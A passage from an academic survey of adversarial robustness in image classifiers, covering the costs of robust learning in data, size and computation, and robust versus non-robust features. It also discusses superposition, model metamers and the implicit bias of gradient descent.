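Standard networks can also represent such a boundary for the images measured. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 training and test images together, and it labelled all the test images correctly and 99.99% of them correctly under attack. This shows that accuracy and robustness don't conflict on these particular images, although the attack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. The result doesn't measure learning, because the network was trained on the test images. The same group's adversarially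 trained network, which had not seen the test images, had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images, so its lack of robustness was mostly on new images.

Natural data also can't determine where in the gap the boundary should go, because no natural examples fall there, however many are collected. Choosing the middle over a position right beside the data requires another reason, such as the rule that small changes never alter the true label.

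### Is human vision an existence proof?

People recognise cats and dogs reliably and don't seem to notice pixel changes of 8/255. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, treat this as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist for many visual tasks. People are accurate partly by definition, since they supplied the labels. Tsipras and colleagues note that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using details that people ignore.

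The evidence that humans are robust is weaker than it appears. Attacks on networks follow the gradient of the loss, which nobody can compute for a brain. Researchers can only design perturbations against artificial networks and test whether they also affect people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues constructed changes that fooled several networks at once, then showed the altered images to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these images than on control images with changes of the same size. The changes were larger than those usually allowed in adversarial attacks, and the short viewing time probably prevented some of the processing that normally corrects mistakes.

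Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. The effect was small, and a forced choice can reveal a bias too weak to make anyone call a vase a cat.

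In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found stronger effects when they constructed image changes against adversarially trained networks. Changes of modest ℓ2 size often made people report a different category, while changes of the same size constructed against ordinary networks had little effect. Attacks on ordinary networks had therefore made human vision look more stable than it is.

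Even perturbations within the standard CIFAR-10 budget can change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested people on images that had fooled a very robust network. Human accuracy levelled off at about 90%, which they attribute to attacked images that no longer fit their original labels. This is compatible with the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, because the distance-based classifier labels an image by the nearest natural image, whereas a person may judge that an image in the gap between classes has started to resemble something else.

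Human vision is still good evidence that robust accuracy on photographs can be far higher than ordinary networks achieve. It isn't evidence that 100% is possible at every perturbation size in common use, and experiments so far haven't found the image changes that most mislead people.

### The cost in data

Yang and colleagues' proof uses the complete sets of natural inputs, which no learner has. In a result they call "No Free Robustness", Prach and Lampert proved that learning a robust classifier can take an enormous number of examples, even when one exists and an accurate classifier is trivial to learn.

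For a training set of n = 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, the construction has d = 23 dimensions. The first 22 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible strings. A fixed table gives each string a label of +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number, say 0.01.

The sign of the last coordinate gives perfect clean accuracy, and this linear rule needs no training. There is also a robust rule, which rounds the first 22 coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the label in the table. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget below 1 can't flip any of those signs, so the rule classifies every input correctly under attack.

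But a learner doesn't know the table. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can set the last coordinate to zero, and the learner must then rely on the first 22. With 50,000 examples, it has seen at most 1.2% of the strings, and for the rest it can only guess. Its average robust error is therefore at least

1/2 − 50,000/2²³ = 49.4%,

so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6% over all possible tables. This holds for every learning algorithm, because it follows from the missing information. The argument is the same as in the no-free-lunch theorem, except that here the clean problem is easy. In addition, the data are 1-separated, since inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. Separation therefore guarantees that a robust boundary exists without making it learnable from a realistic sample.

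About 16 million examples would cover 98% of the strings and allow a robust accuracy of 99%. Each extra coordinate doubles that number. Prach and Lampert also proved an upper limit on the number of examples needed for inputs in the d-dimensional unit cube. If a classifier with an ℓ∞ margin of m everywhere exists, 37 × ⌈1/m⌉ᵈ examples are enough to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at a budget of m/2 by copying the label of the nearest training example. With m = 0.1 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples.

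CIFAR-10 images don't vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions. Prach and Lampert estimate an effective dimension of about 28, based on how slowly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the dataset grows. Even with so few effective dimensions, the nearest-neighbour method would need at least 10³¹ images for typical neighbours to be about 1 apart in ℓ2 distance. Other learners might need fewer, as neural networks do for accuracy on unperturbed images.

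Their experiments measured the effect of more data on networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For such a network, a gap of more than √2 ε between the two largest scores guarantees that no ℓ2 change of size up to ε alters the label. The certified robust accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with such a gap, and it can't exceed the true robust accuracy. At ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points, and the full training set gave 62%. If the gain per doubling stayed the same, reaching 99% would take more than seven further doublings, or over 8 million images. That estimate is probably too low, because the curve flattened on the easier MNIST images as it approached 100%. Training longer on the same images helped much less than adding images.

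Prach and Lampert then looked in CIFAR-10 for a counterpart to the small last coordinate. They kept only some of the images' principal components and trained new networks on the result. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
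|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance but are enough for an ordinary network to reach 85% accuracy. They are too small for robust classification, since a change within the budget can overwhelm them. Removing components 17–512 lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 8 points and the certified robust accuracy by 27. CIFAR-10 therefore has many small, informative directions, like the last coordinate in the theorem. Unlike in the theorem, its large directions also allow a good deal of generalisation, so robust training works to some extent.

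The idea that robustness requires extra data is older. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), considered two classes normally distributed around opposite centres in d dimensions. As Prach and Lampert summarise the result, one example is enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one at an ℓ∞ budget ε needs a number of examples proportional to at least ε²√d/log d. At a fixed budget, moving from MNIST's 784 dimensions to ImageNet's 150,528 raises this lower bound about eightfold. The growth is much slower than in the No Free Robustness theorem, whose random table has no pattern to learn.

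### The cost in network size

Even unlimited data might not be enough if the network is too small. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved an exponential lower bound on network size in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, using a construction much like that of Prach and Lampert. The first d − 1 coordinates place each input on a grid with at least 2r between neighbouring points. The label depends only on whether the last coordinate is slightly above or slightly below 1/2, so a flat boundary at 1/2 has perfect clean accuracy.

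An attacker can move every input onto that flat boundary with a tiny change. For any pattern of labels, a robust network must therefore label the grid points correctly without using the last coordinate. The number of points grows exponentially with d, but a network's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, grows only polynomially with its number of parameters. So for some patterns, a network with too few parameters must fail under attack on at least a fixed share of the points.

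The required number of parameters is at least proportional to (2r)^(−(d − 1)/6). For CIFAR-10's dimension and separation of 0.212, this is about 10³⁴⁵, ignoring constants. By contrast, Li and colleagues show that fitting N separated training examples robustly takes only about N × d parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This matches Prach and Lampert's experiments, in which 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly and robustly but did much worse on new images.

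The exponential bound describes the worst patterns of labels, and real ones may be much simpler. Li and colleagues also have a lower bound for data that occupy only k dimensions, which is proportional to

(2r√(d/k))^(−k/2).

With 2r = 0.212, d = 3,072 and the estimate k = 28, the number in brackets is about 2.2, so the bound is far below 1. Unless the unknown constant is very large, the bound places no limit on networks for CIFAR-10.

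In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke found a more moderate requirement for robustness. They considered models with p parameters, trained on n noisily labeled examples in d dimensions. If such a model's training error is below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Distances are scaled so that a typical input has length 1.

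The proof uses concentration of measure. In many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes almost the same value at nearly every input. The chance that one such function matches the noise at n random inputs is therefore roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters gives only about exp(p) different functions to try, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving this inequality for L gives the law.

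CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. A smooth fit, with L close to 1, would need about that many parameters. With 1.5 million parameters, L would have to be at least about 10. Dividing the scores by a constant would lower L, but the scores would then no longer fit the labels, which have a fixed size. If only about 28 dimensions mattered, by a similar calculation a smooth fit would need 1.4 million parameters.

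The law assumes that the labels are partly random and that the model fits some of this randomness. It sets no requirement when the labels are noiseless, and most CIFAR-10 labels are correct. It also assumes that the distribution of inputs produces concentration and that the parameters are limited in size. Li and colleagues point out that the law concerns the fit to the training data and the Lipschitz constant, not robust accuracy on new inputs. A network with more than nd parameters could therefore still be fragile.

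### The cost in computation

Even when a small sample contains enough information to identify a robust boundary, finding it may take too much computing time. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task where this happens. An accurate linear classifier is easy to learn for this task. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it if computing time is unlimited. But no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find it. This result applies to a broad family of methods, including most uses of gradient descent, but doesn't rule out every fast algorithm.

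In a simple variant of Prach and Lampert's construction, an unknown parity over 100 coordinates replaces the table, and the small last coordinate still reveals the label. Solving linear equations efficiently finds the parity from about 110 examples, which gives a robust classifier. An algorithm that learns only from averages can't find the parity efficiently, but it easily finds the last coordinate, which gives perfect accuracy on clean data but no robustness.

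Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, given unlimited time. This doesn't contradict the No Free Robustness theorem, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities to rule out. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities over 100 coordinates, so the base-2 logarithm is 100, whereas for tables over 22 coordinates it is 4.2 million.

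### Learnable classes and robust learning

In ordinary PAC learning, a class is learnable if its VC dimension is finite. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that every such class is also robustly learnable by an improper learner, which may return a classifier outside the class. Some classes, even with a VC dimension of 1, cannot be robustly learned by any proper learner, which must return a classifier from the class.

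An example shows why. Suppose there are 2,000 well-separated images, all with the true label "positive". Each candidate classifier labels everything positive except 1,000 isolated points, each within the perturbation budget of a different image. There is one candidate for each choice of 1,000 images, and no two candidates share an isolated point. The VC dimension of this set of candidates is only 1. For it to be higher, the candidates would have to give some pair of points all four combinations of labels. One candidate would then label only the first point negative and another would label both negative, so the two would share an isolated point, which the construction rules out.

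Now suppose the natural distribution consists of 1,000 of these images, all equally likely. One candidate has all its flaws next to the other 1,000 images, so it is perfectly robust. A proper learner with 500 examples can avoid candidates with flaws next to the images it has seen. But it must still choose a candidate with 1,000 flaws next to the remaining 1,500 images, at least 500 of which are in the natural distribution. On average, at least 333 of the flaws will be next to natural images, which gives a robust error of about 33% or more. The same problem arises with a larger sample if the collection of images is large enough. Every candidate has perfect clean accuracy, so testing on ordinary images would not reveal the robust error.

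An improper learner can label every input positive. That classifier is outside the class, but it makes no errors under any attack. Robust learning needs a different measure of complexity because every input near an error also counts as an error. Mahloujifar and colleagues similarly note that enlarging their error regions can produce a very high VC dimension even when the original regions have a low one.

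The general method of Montasser and colleagues trains several classifiers from the class on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. The number of examples their guarantee requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, whereas in ordinary learning it grows roughly in proportion. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can find a classifier in the class that fits its training examples under every allowed change, which may be computationally hard.

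## What has an accurate but fragile classifier learned?

A network with high clean accuracy and thin margins may have learned roughly the category people have in mind, but with errors close to most images. Or it may have learned a different rule that gives the same answers on natural inputs, such as one that relies on the small last coordinate in Prach and Lampert's construction. Both would give high clean accuracy, so researchers have looked for evidence in what other networks learn from adversarial examples and in how networks store information. A "smooth" boundary again means one with a wide margin.

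### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on a different rule. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the natural distribution. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker changes each input, within the budget, to minimize y × f(x). A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on natural inputs, but an attacker can push the average below zero.

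The artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds of feature. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 lowers it only to 0.84. The non-robust feature, the average of the 10,000 weak features, is slightly more useful on natural inputs, at about 0.95 after scaling, but the same attack reverses its usefulness to −0.95.

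For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula that for ℓ2 attacks becomes

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε/s,

where s is the standard deviation of natural inputs along the feature's direction. Suppose the usefulness is 0.3 and the budget is 0.5. If s is 5, the robust usefulness is 0.2, but if s is 0.5, it is −0.7. Non-robust features therefore tend to lie in directions where images vary little, the same directions towards which Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt. Goh measured the principal components of CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. The less robust components were also less useful, and none stood out as both useful and non-robust. He could, however, combine many weak, non-robust components into a single useful one.

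Goh also found a flaw in the definition. The strong feature from the example above can be combined with a meaningless pattern of equal variance that an attacker can shift by 10 units. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.90/√2, or 0.64, and an attack pushes it far below zero. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part. A network that relied on this mixture would have learned the intended category with an error added, but the definition alone can't distinguish this from learning a pattern that is both predictive and fragile in itself.

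### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment helps to separate them. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then altered each training image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that this network would give it a chosen target label, and relabelled the image with that target. The target was random in one version of the experiment, while in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog", although people would still see a cat or a dog. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, using a maximum distance of 3.

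| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. In the next-class version, the trained network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and gave only 16.2% of them the next class's label. A network that had learned only what people can see would have called ordinary cats "deer" and got almost everything wrong.

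The new network had never seen a deer labelled "deer". Only the perturbations in its training images were related to deer, so it must have learned to connect deer with their label from the perturbations. The test photographs contain no perturbations, yet the network could recognise deer in them. Whatever it learned from the perturbations must therefore also occur in natural photographs of deer. If the perturbations had only triggered a quirk of the first network, the new one could have learned the quirk, but this wouldn't have helped it recognise real deer.

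*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested another explanation for the result. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards the label. A network could learn the category from this weak but robust signal. With swapped labels, the feature would still be 0.9 for a cat labelled "dog", so relying on it would lead the network to the wrong answer.

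Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8% after training on the next-class set. He concluded that robust features explain part of the random-label result, and that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the next-class result. The 43.7% accuracy from the next-class set is therefore better evidence that non-robust features help classify ordinary images than the 63.3% from the random-label set.

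A control experiment also supports this conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the next-class version with perturbations constructed against an adversarially trained network. The new network classified only 5.8% of test images correctly and gave 65.5% the next class's label. These perturbations contained little predictive information, so the new network learned from the visible animals and objects.

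### Images rebuilt from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated training image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the label of the image they were matching. They built a second dataset the same way, using an ordinary network. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with ℓ2 attacks.

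| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The last network never trained on adversarial examples, but it was far more robust than one trained normally on the original photographs. Ordinary training therefore doesn't produce a completely fragile network from every dataset. However, the last network was less robust than the one used to rebuild the images, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

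Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that networks trained on such "robust" images had limited robustness to AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, when perturbations were bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. Other learning methods gained hardly any robustness from the same images. The experiment with "robust" images is therefore weaker evidence for robust features than the relabelling experiment is for non-robust ones.

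The images rebuilt from the ordinary network are perhaps more surprising. They mostly resembled the unrelated starting image, so a picture labelled "frog" might look like a truck and would do little to teach a person what frogs look like. Training on these images still gave 87.7% clean accuracy.

### Is the information in the images or in the labels?

Both experiments use a trained network to create the new dataset. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that such a network can pass on information without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with the wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the test set.

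In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing with these labels, then recognised 91% of handwritten digits. He concluded that the wrong labels contain information about the first network's boundary, and that the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of the same effect.

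Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their hypothesis predicts this kind of copying. A half-trained network might call a horse on a green background a "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. The new network would learn to associate green with "frog", which helps on real photographs. Copying a rule improves test accuracy only if the rule works on the test images.

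This answers most of the objection. Wallace's results do show that a network can learn about digits from a dress that contains nothing like an "8". Similarly, a perturbation only has to reveal enough of the first network's rule for another network to use that rule on photographs, which doesn't require a complete, natural deer pattern. But the relabelling experiment still shows that some of the directions that make the first network fragile also make it accurate.

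### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Other adversarial examples seem to be plain errors. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for changes that would fool one CIFAR-10 network and leave others unaffected. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack, t is the target label and y is the true one. The networks f₁ to f₁₀ have the same design as f but different random starting weights. The first term makes f answer t, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct.

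| Attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after relabelling experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last column is the test accuracy of a network trained on the perturbed images with next-class labels. With Nakkiran's perturbations, accuracy was low because the network gave more than 70% of test images the next class's label, which shows that it had learned from the visible content. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls inputs of this kind "adversarial bugs", because they don't add or remove features of the data.

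In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claimed that useful, non-robust features cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing errors in a network would not be enough. But Nakkiran's attack succeeded on almost every image within the usual ℓ∞ budget, so a defence that removed the non-robust features and left these errors would fail too.

Nakkiran's results also show that the preference for non-robust features depends on the experimental setup. With the standard ℓ∞ attack, the new network assigned the next class's label to 40.4% of test images and the correct label to only 23.7%. In the original experiment, which used a much smaller ℓ2 budget and a different network, correct labels were more common than the next class's.

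Nakkiran constructed a problem with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense of the term. Each image is nearly all black or all white, with pixel values close to −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier is perfectly robust up to an ℓ∞ change of 0.9. But a large network that fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels gave a different answer on almost all test images after a change of only 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The fully trained network had learned the intended categories first, and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels.

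### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that many adversarial examples made for one network also fool others trained on different data. Shared non-robust features would explain this. If two networks learn the same predictive patterns from photographs of deer, adding these patterns to a picture of a cat should make both more likely to classify it as a deer.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on a next-class dataset constructed with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the pattern, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn from them. Five designs aren't many, but both experiments support the conclusion that a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to reflect something in the data than an accident of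 one network.

Li and colleagues found a limit to this sharing. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which need no labels, the network learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones.

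They also report that adversarial examples for a network trained with one method hardly transfer to networks trained with another, and conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to the learning method and not truly useful. This partly changes the meaning of "useful". Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label, and a feature can do that without helping to fill in a missing patch. But the poor transfer is evidence against the idea that non-robust features are in the photographs for any network to find. Which ones a network learns seems to depend on its training task as well as its data.

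### Features that share dimensions

A different explanation is based on how networks store what they learn. In this account, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a property such as "has fur". A layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store more than d of them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

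Suppose feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and strength aᵢ. The network's reading for feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the other features. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap vᵢ · vⱼ of about 0.1. If two other features are present at strength 1, they change the reading by at most about 0.2, and a network that ignores readings below 0.3 is unaffected. But an attacker who changes 100 other features by only 0.05 each, all in the right direction, adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arithmetic is much like that of many small pixel changes adding up, except that the features can be unrelated to the one under attack.

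In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, circulated from 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the true label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute it exactly after any change to the input. A linear network had to compress the evidence into m numbers, fewer than k, before choosing a class.

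In such a network, the most efficient ℓ2 attack from class s to class t changes each piece of evidence in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence and the w's are the directions it uses to read out the two classes. Evidence for an unrelated class also changes if its direction overlaps with wₜ − wₛ. Real attacks matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. That isn't very surprising, since the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attack follows a gradient.

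Removing the compression is a better test. When m equalled k, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the true label. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes increased. So in this task, the compressed network has learned roughly the intended rule, and interference between classes causes its errors.

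The same task gives another reason why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points, with seven classes stored in two dimensions. When all the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged the classes in different ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs varied in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating a whole arrangement makes no difference, because it leaves every overlap unchanged.

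The evidence from images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They compared the overlaps between class directions with each attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten.

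With two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten scores, so changing one score almost has to change the others in a fixed pattern. That network's clean accuracy was also only 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and attacks could still succeed, but the overlap between classes explained little about the attacks. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, had a similar effect to a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

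### Does robustness reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the data, the more of them the networks stored, and the more an attack damaged the reconstruction. Vulnerability dipped, however, when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

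Adversarial training had the opposite effect. It made these networks store fewer features, and the average overlap between features was about half as large as in ordinary networks. Robust networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can count the features of a real image network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximately reconstructs each set of activations from a few directions chosen from a large learned collection. Among four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different levels of adversarial training, the more robust ones had activations that were easier to reconstruct. Attacks also activated more directions. In the last stage, a many-step attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351,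 but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis take the easier reconstruction as a sign of less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But the activations might also be easier to reconstruct if adversarial training had reduced the number of dimensions in which they vary, which would not necessarily mean less superposition, because a few dimensions can hold many overlapping features or only a few separate ones. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so the image experiments support only half of the causal argument.

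### Where the two accounts disagree

Under both accounts, a network can be accurate on natural images and fragile near them, but the accounts differ on what an attack changes. In the features account, the perturbation adds a pattern that does predict "deer" in photographs. In the superposition account, it slightly activates many features that may have nothing to do with deer, and their interference adds up to a strong reading for "deer".

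The features account predicts that a network could be fragile even if every feature had its own dimension. The linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s is an example, since it was fragile but had no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features. Superposition explains how networks that depend on exactly the same inputs can still share few adversarial examples. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the transfer rate was 5%, which shared features alone wouldn't predict.

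The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. But it isn't obvious why a new network would learn to recognise deer from slight traces of unrelated features, unless it arranges its features much as the original network does. This could be tested by training networks with different feature arrangements on the same relabelled images, but neither paper reports such an experiment. Nakkiran's perturbations are easier to explain as interference specific to one network, because they affect that network and others learn nothing from them.

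### Different pictures, same activations

Adversarial examples show that a network can respond to changes that people barely notice, but networks also fail to respond to changes that people find enormous. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied this second failure in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen stage of a network. They made each metamer by adjusting noise until its activations matched, then asked people to identify it.

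They did this for networks that recognise images and for networks that recognise speech. People could usually recognise metamers matched at an early stage, but those matched at late stages were often completely unrecognisable, even though the networks gave them the same label as the original. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still did worse than the networks. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network seems to ignore some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore.

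This is a stronger result than a confident label on an image of noise, which Salvatore and colleagues obtained, because a metamer matches a whole layer of activations, not just the final answer. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt images in their experiments with almost the same procedure. A picture that looks like a truck but has the activations of a frog is in effect a metamer of that frog for the ordinary network.

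Metamers and adversarial examples are separate problems, and Feather and colleagues found that a network's robustness doesn't reliably predict how recognisable its metamers are. The rule that classifies points on Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres by their length shows why. It is accurate and has a wide margin, but it gives the same score to all points of equal length, however far apart they are. This is harmless for the spheres, where only length matters. A classifier of photographs, however, could withstand every small change to a natural image and still label pictures "frog" when nobody would see a frog in them.

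## Why does ordinary training settle on a fragile boundary?

On standard image sets, a boundary that is both accurate and robust seems to exist, and ordinary networks can represent one for the images that researchers have measured. Ordinary training still produces boundaries with thin margins. Many boundaries fit the same training labels, so part of the explanation must be which one gradient descent reaches. The shape of the data may also matter, and so may the fact that fragile rules are often simpler than robust ones. As before, a "smooth" boundary is one with a wide margin.

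### What gradient descent selects

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of the solutions that fit the data and not others, although nobody asked it to. Theorists understand it best for two-layer ReLU networks with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The score of such a network is

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_mσ(w_m·x + b_m),

where σ is the ReLU function and m is the number of hidden units, or neurons. The loss on each example is exp(−y f(x)) or the similar logistic loss. It approaches zero as the score grows but never gets there, so the weights keep growing even after the network labels every training example correctly. Doubling all the weights and biases would multiply every score by 4 and leave every label the same. The boundary therefore depends only on the relative sizes of the parameters. If θ is the vector of all the weights and biases, this means that only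 its direction matters.

Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed where this direction ends up under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training reaches a low enough loss, the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Theorists call this maximising the margin in parameter space. A stationary point of this problem satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but it may not be a minimum.

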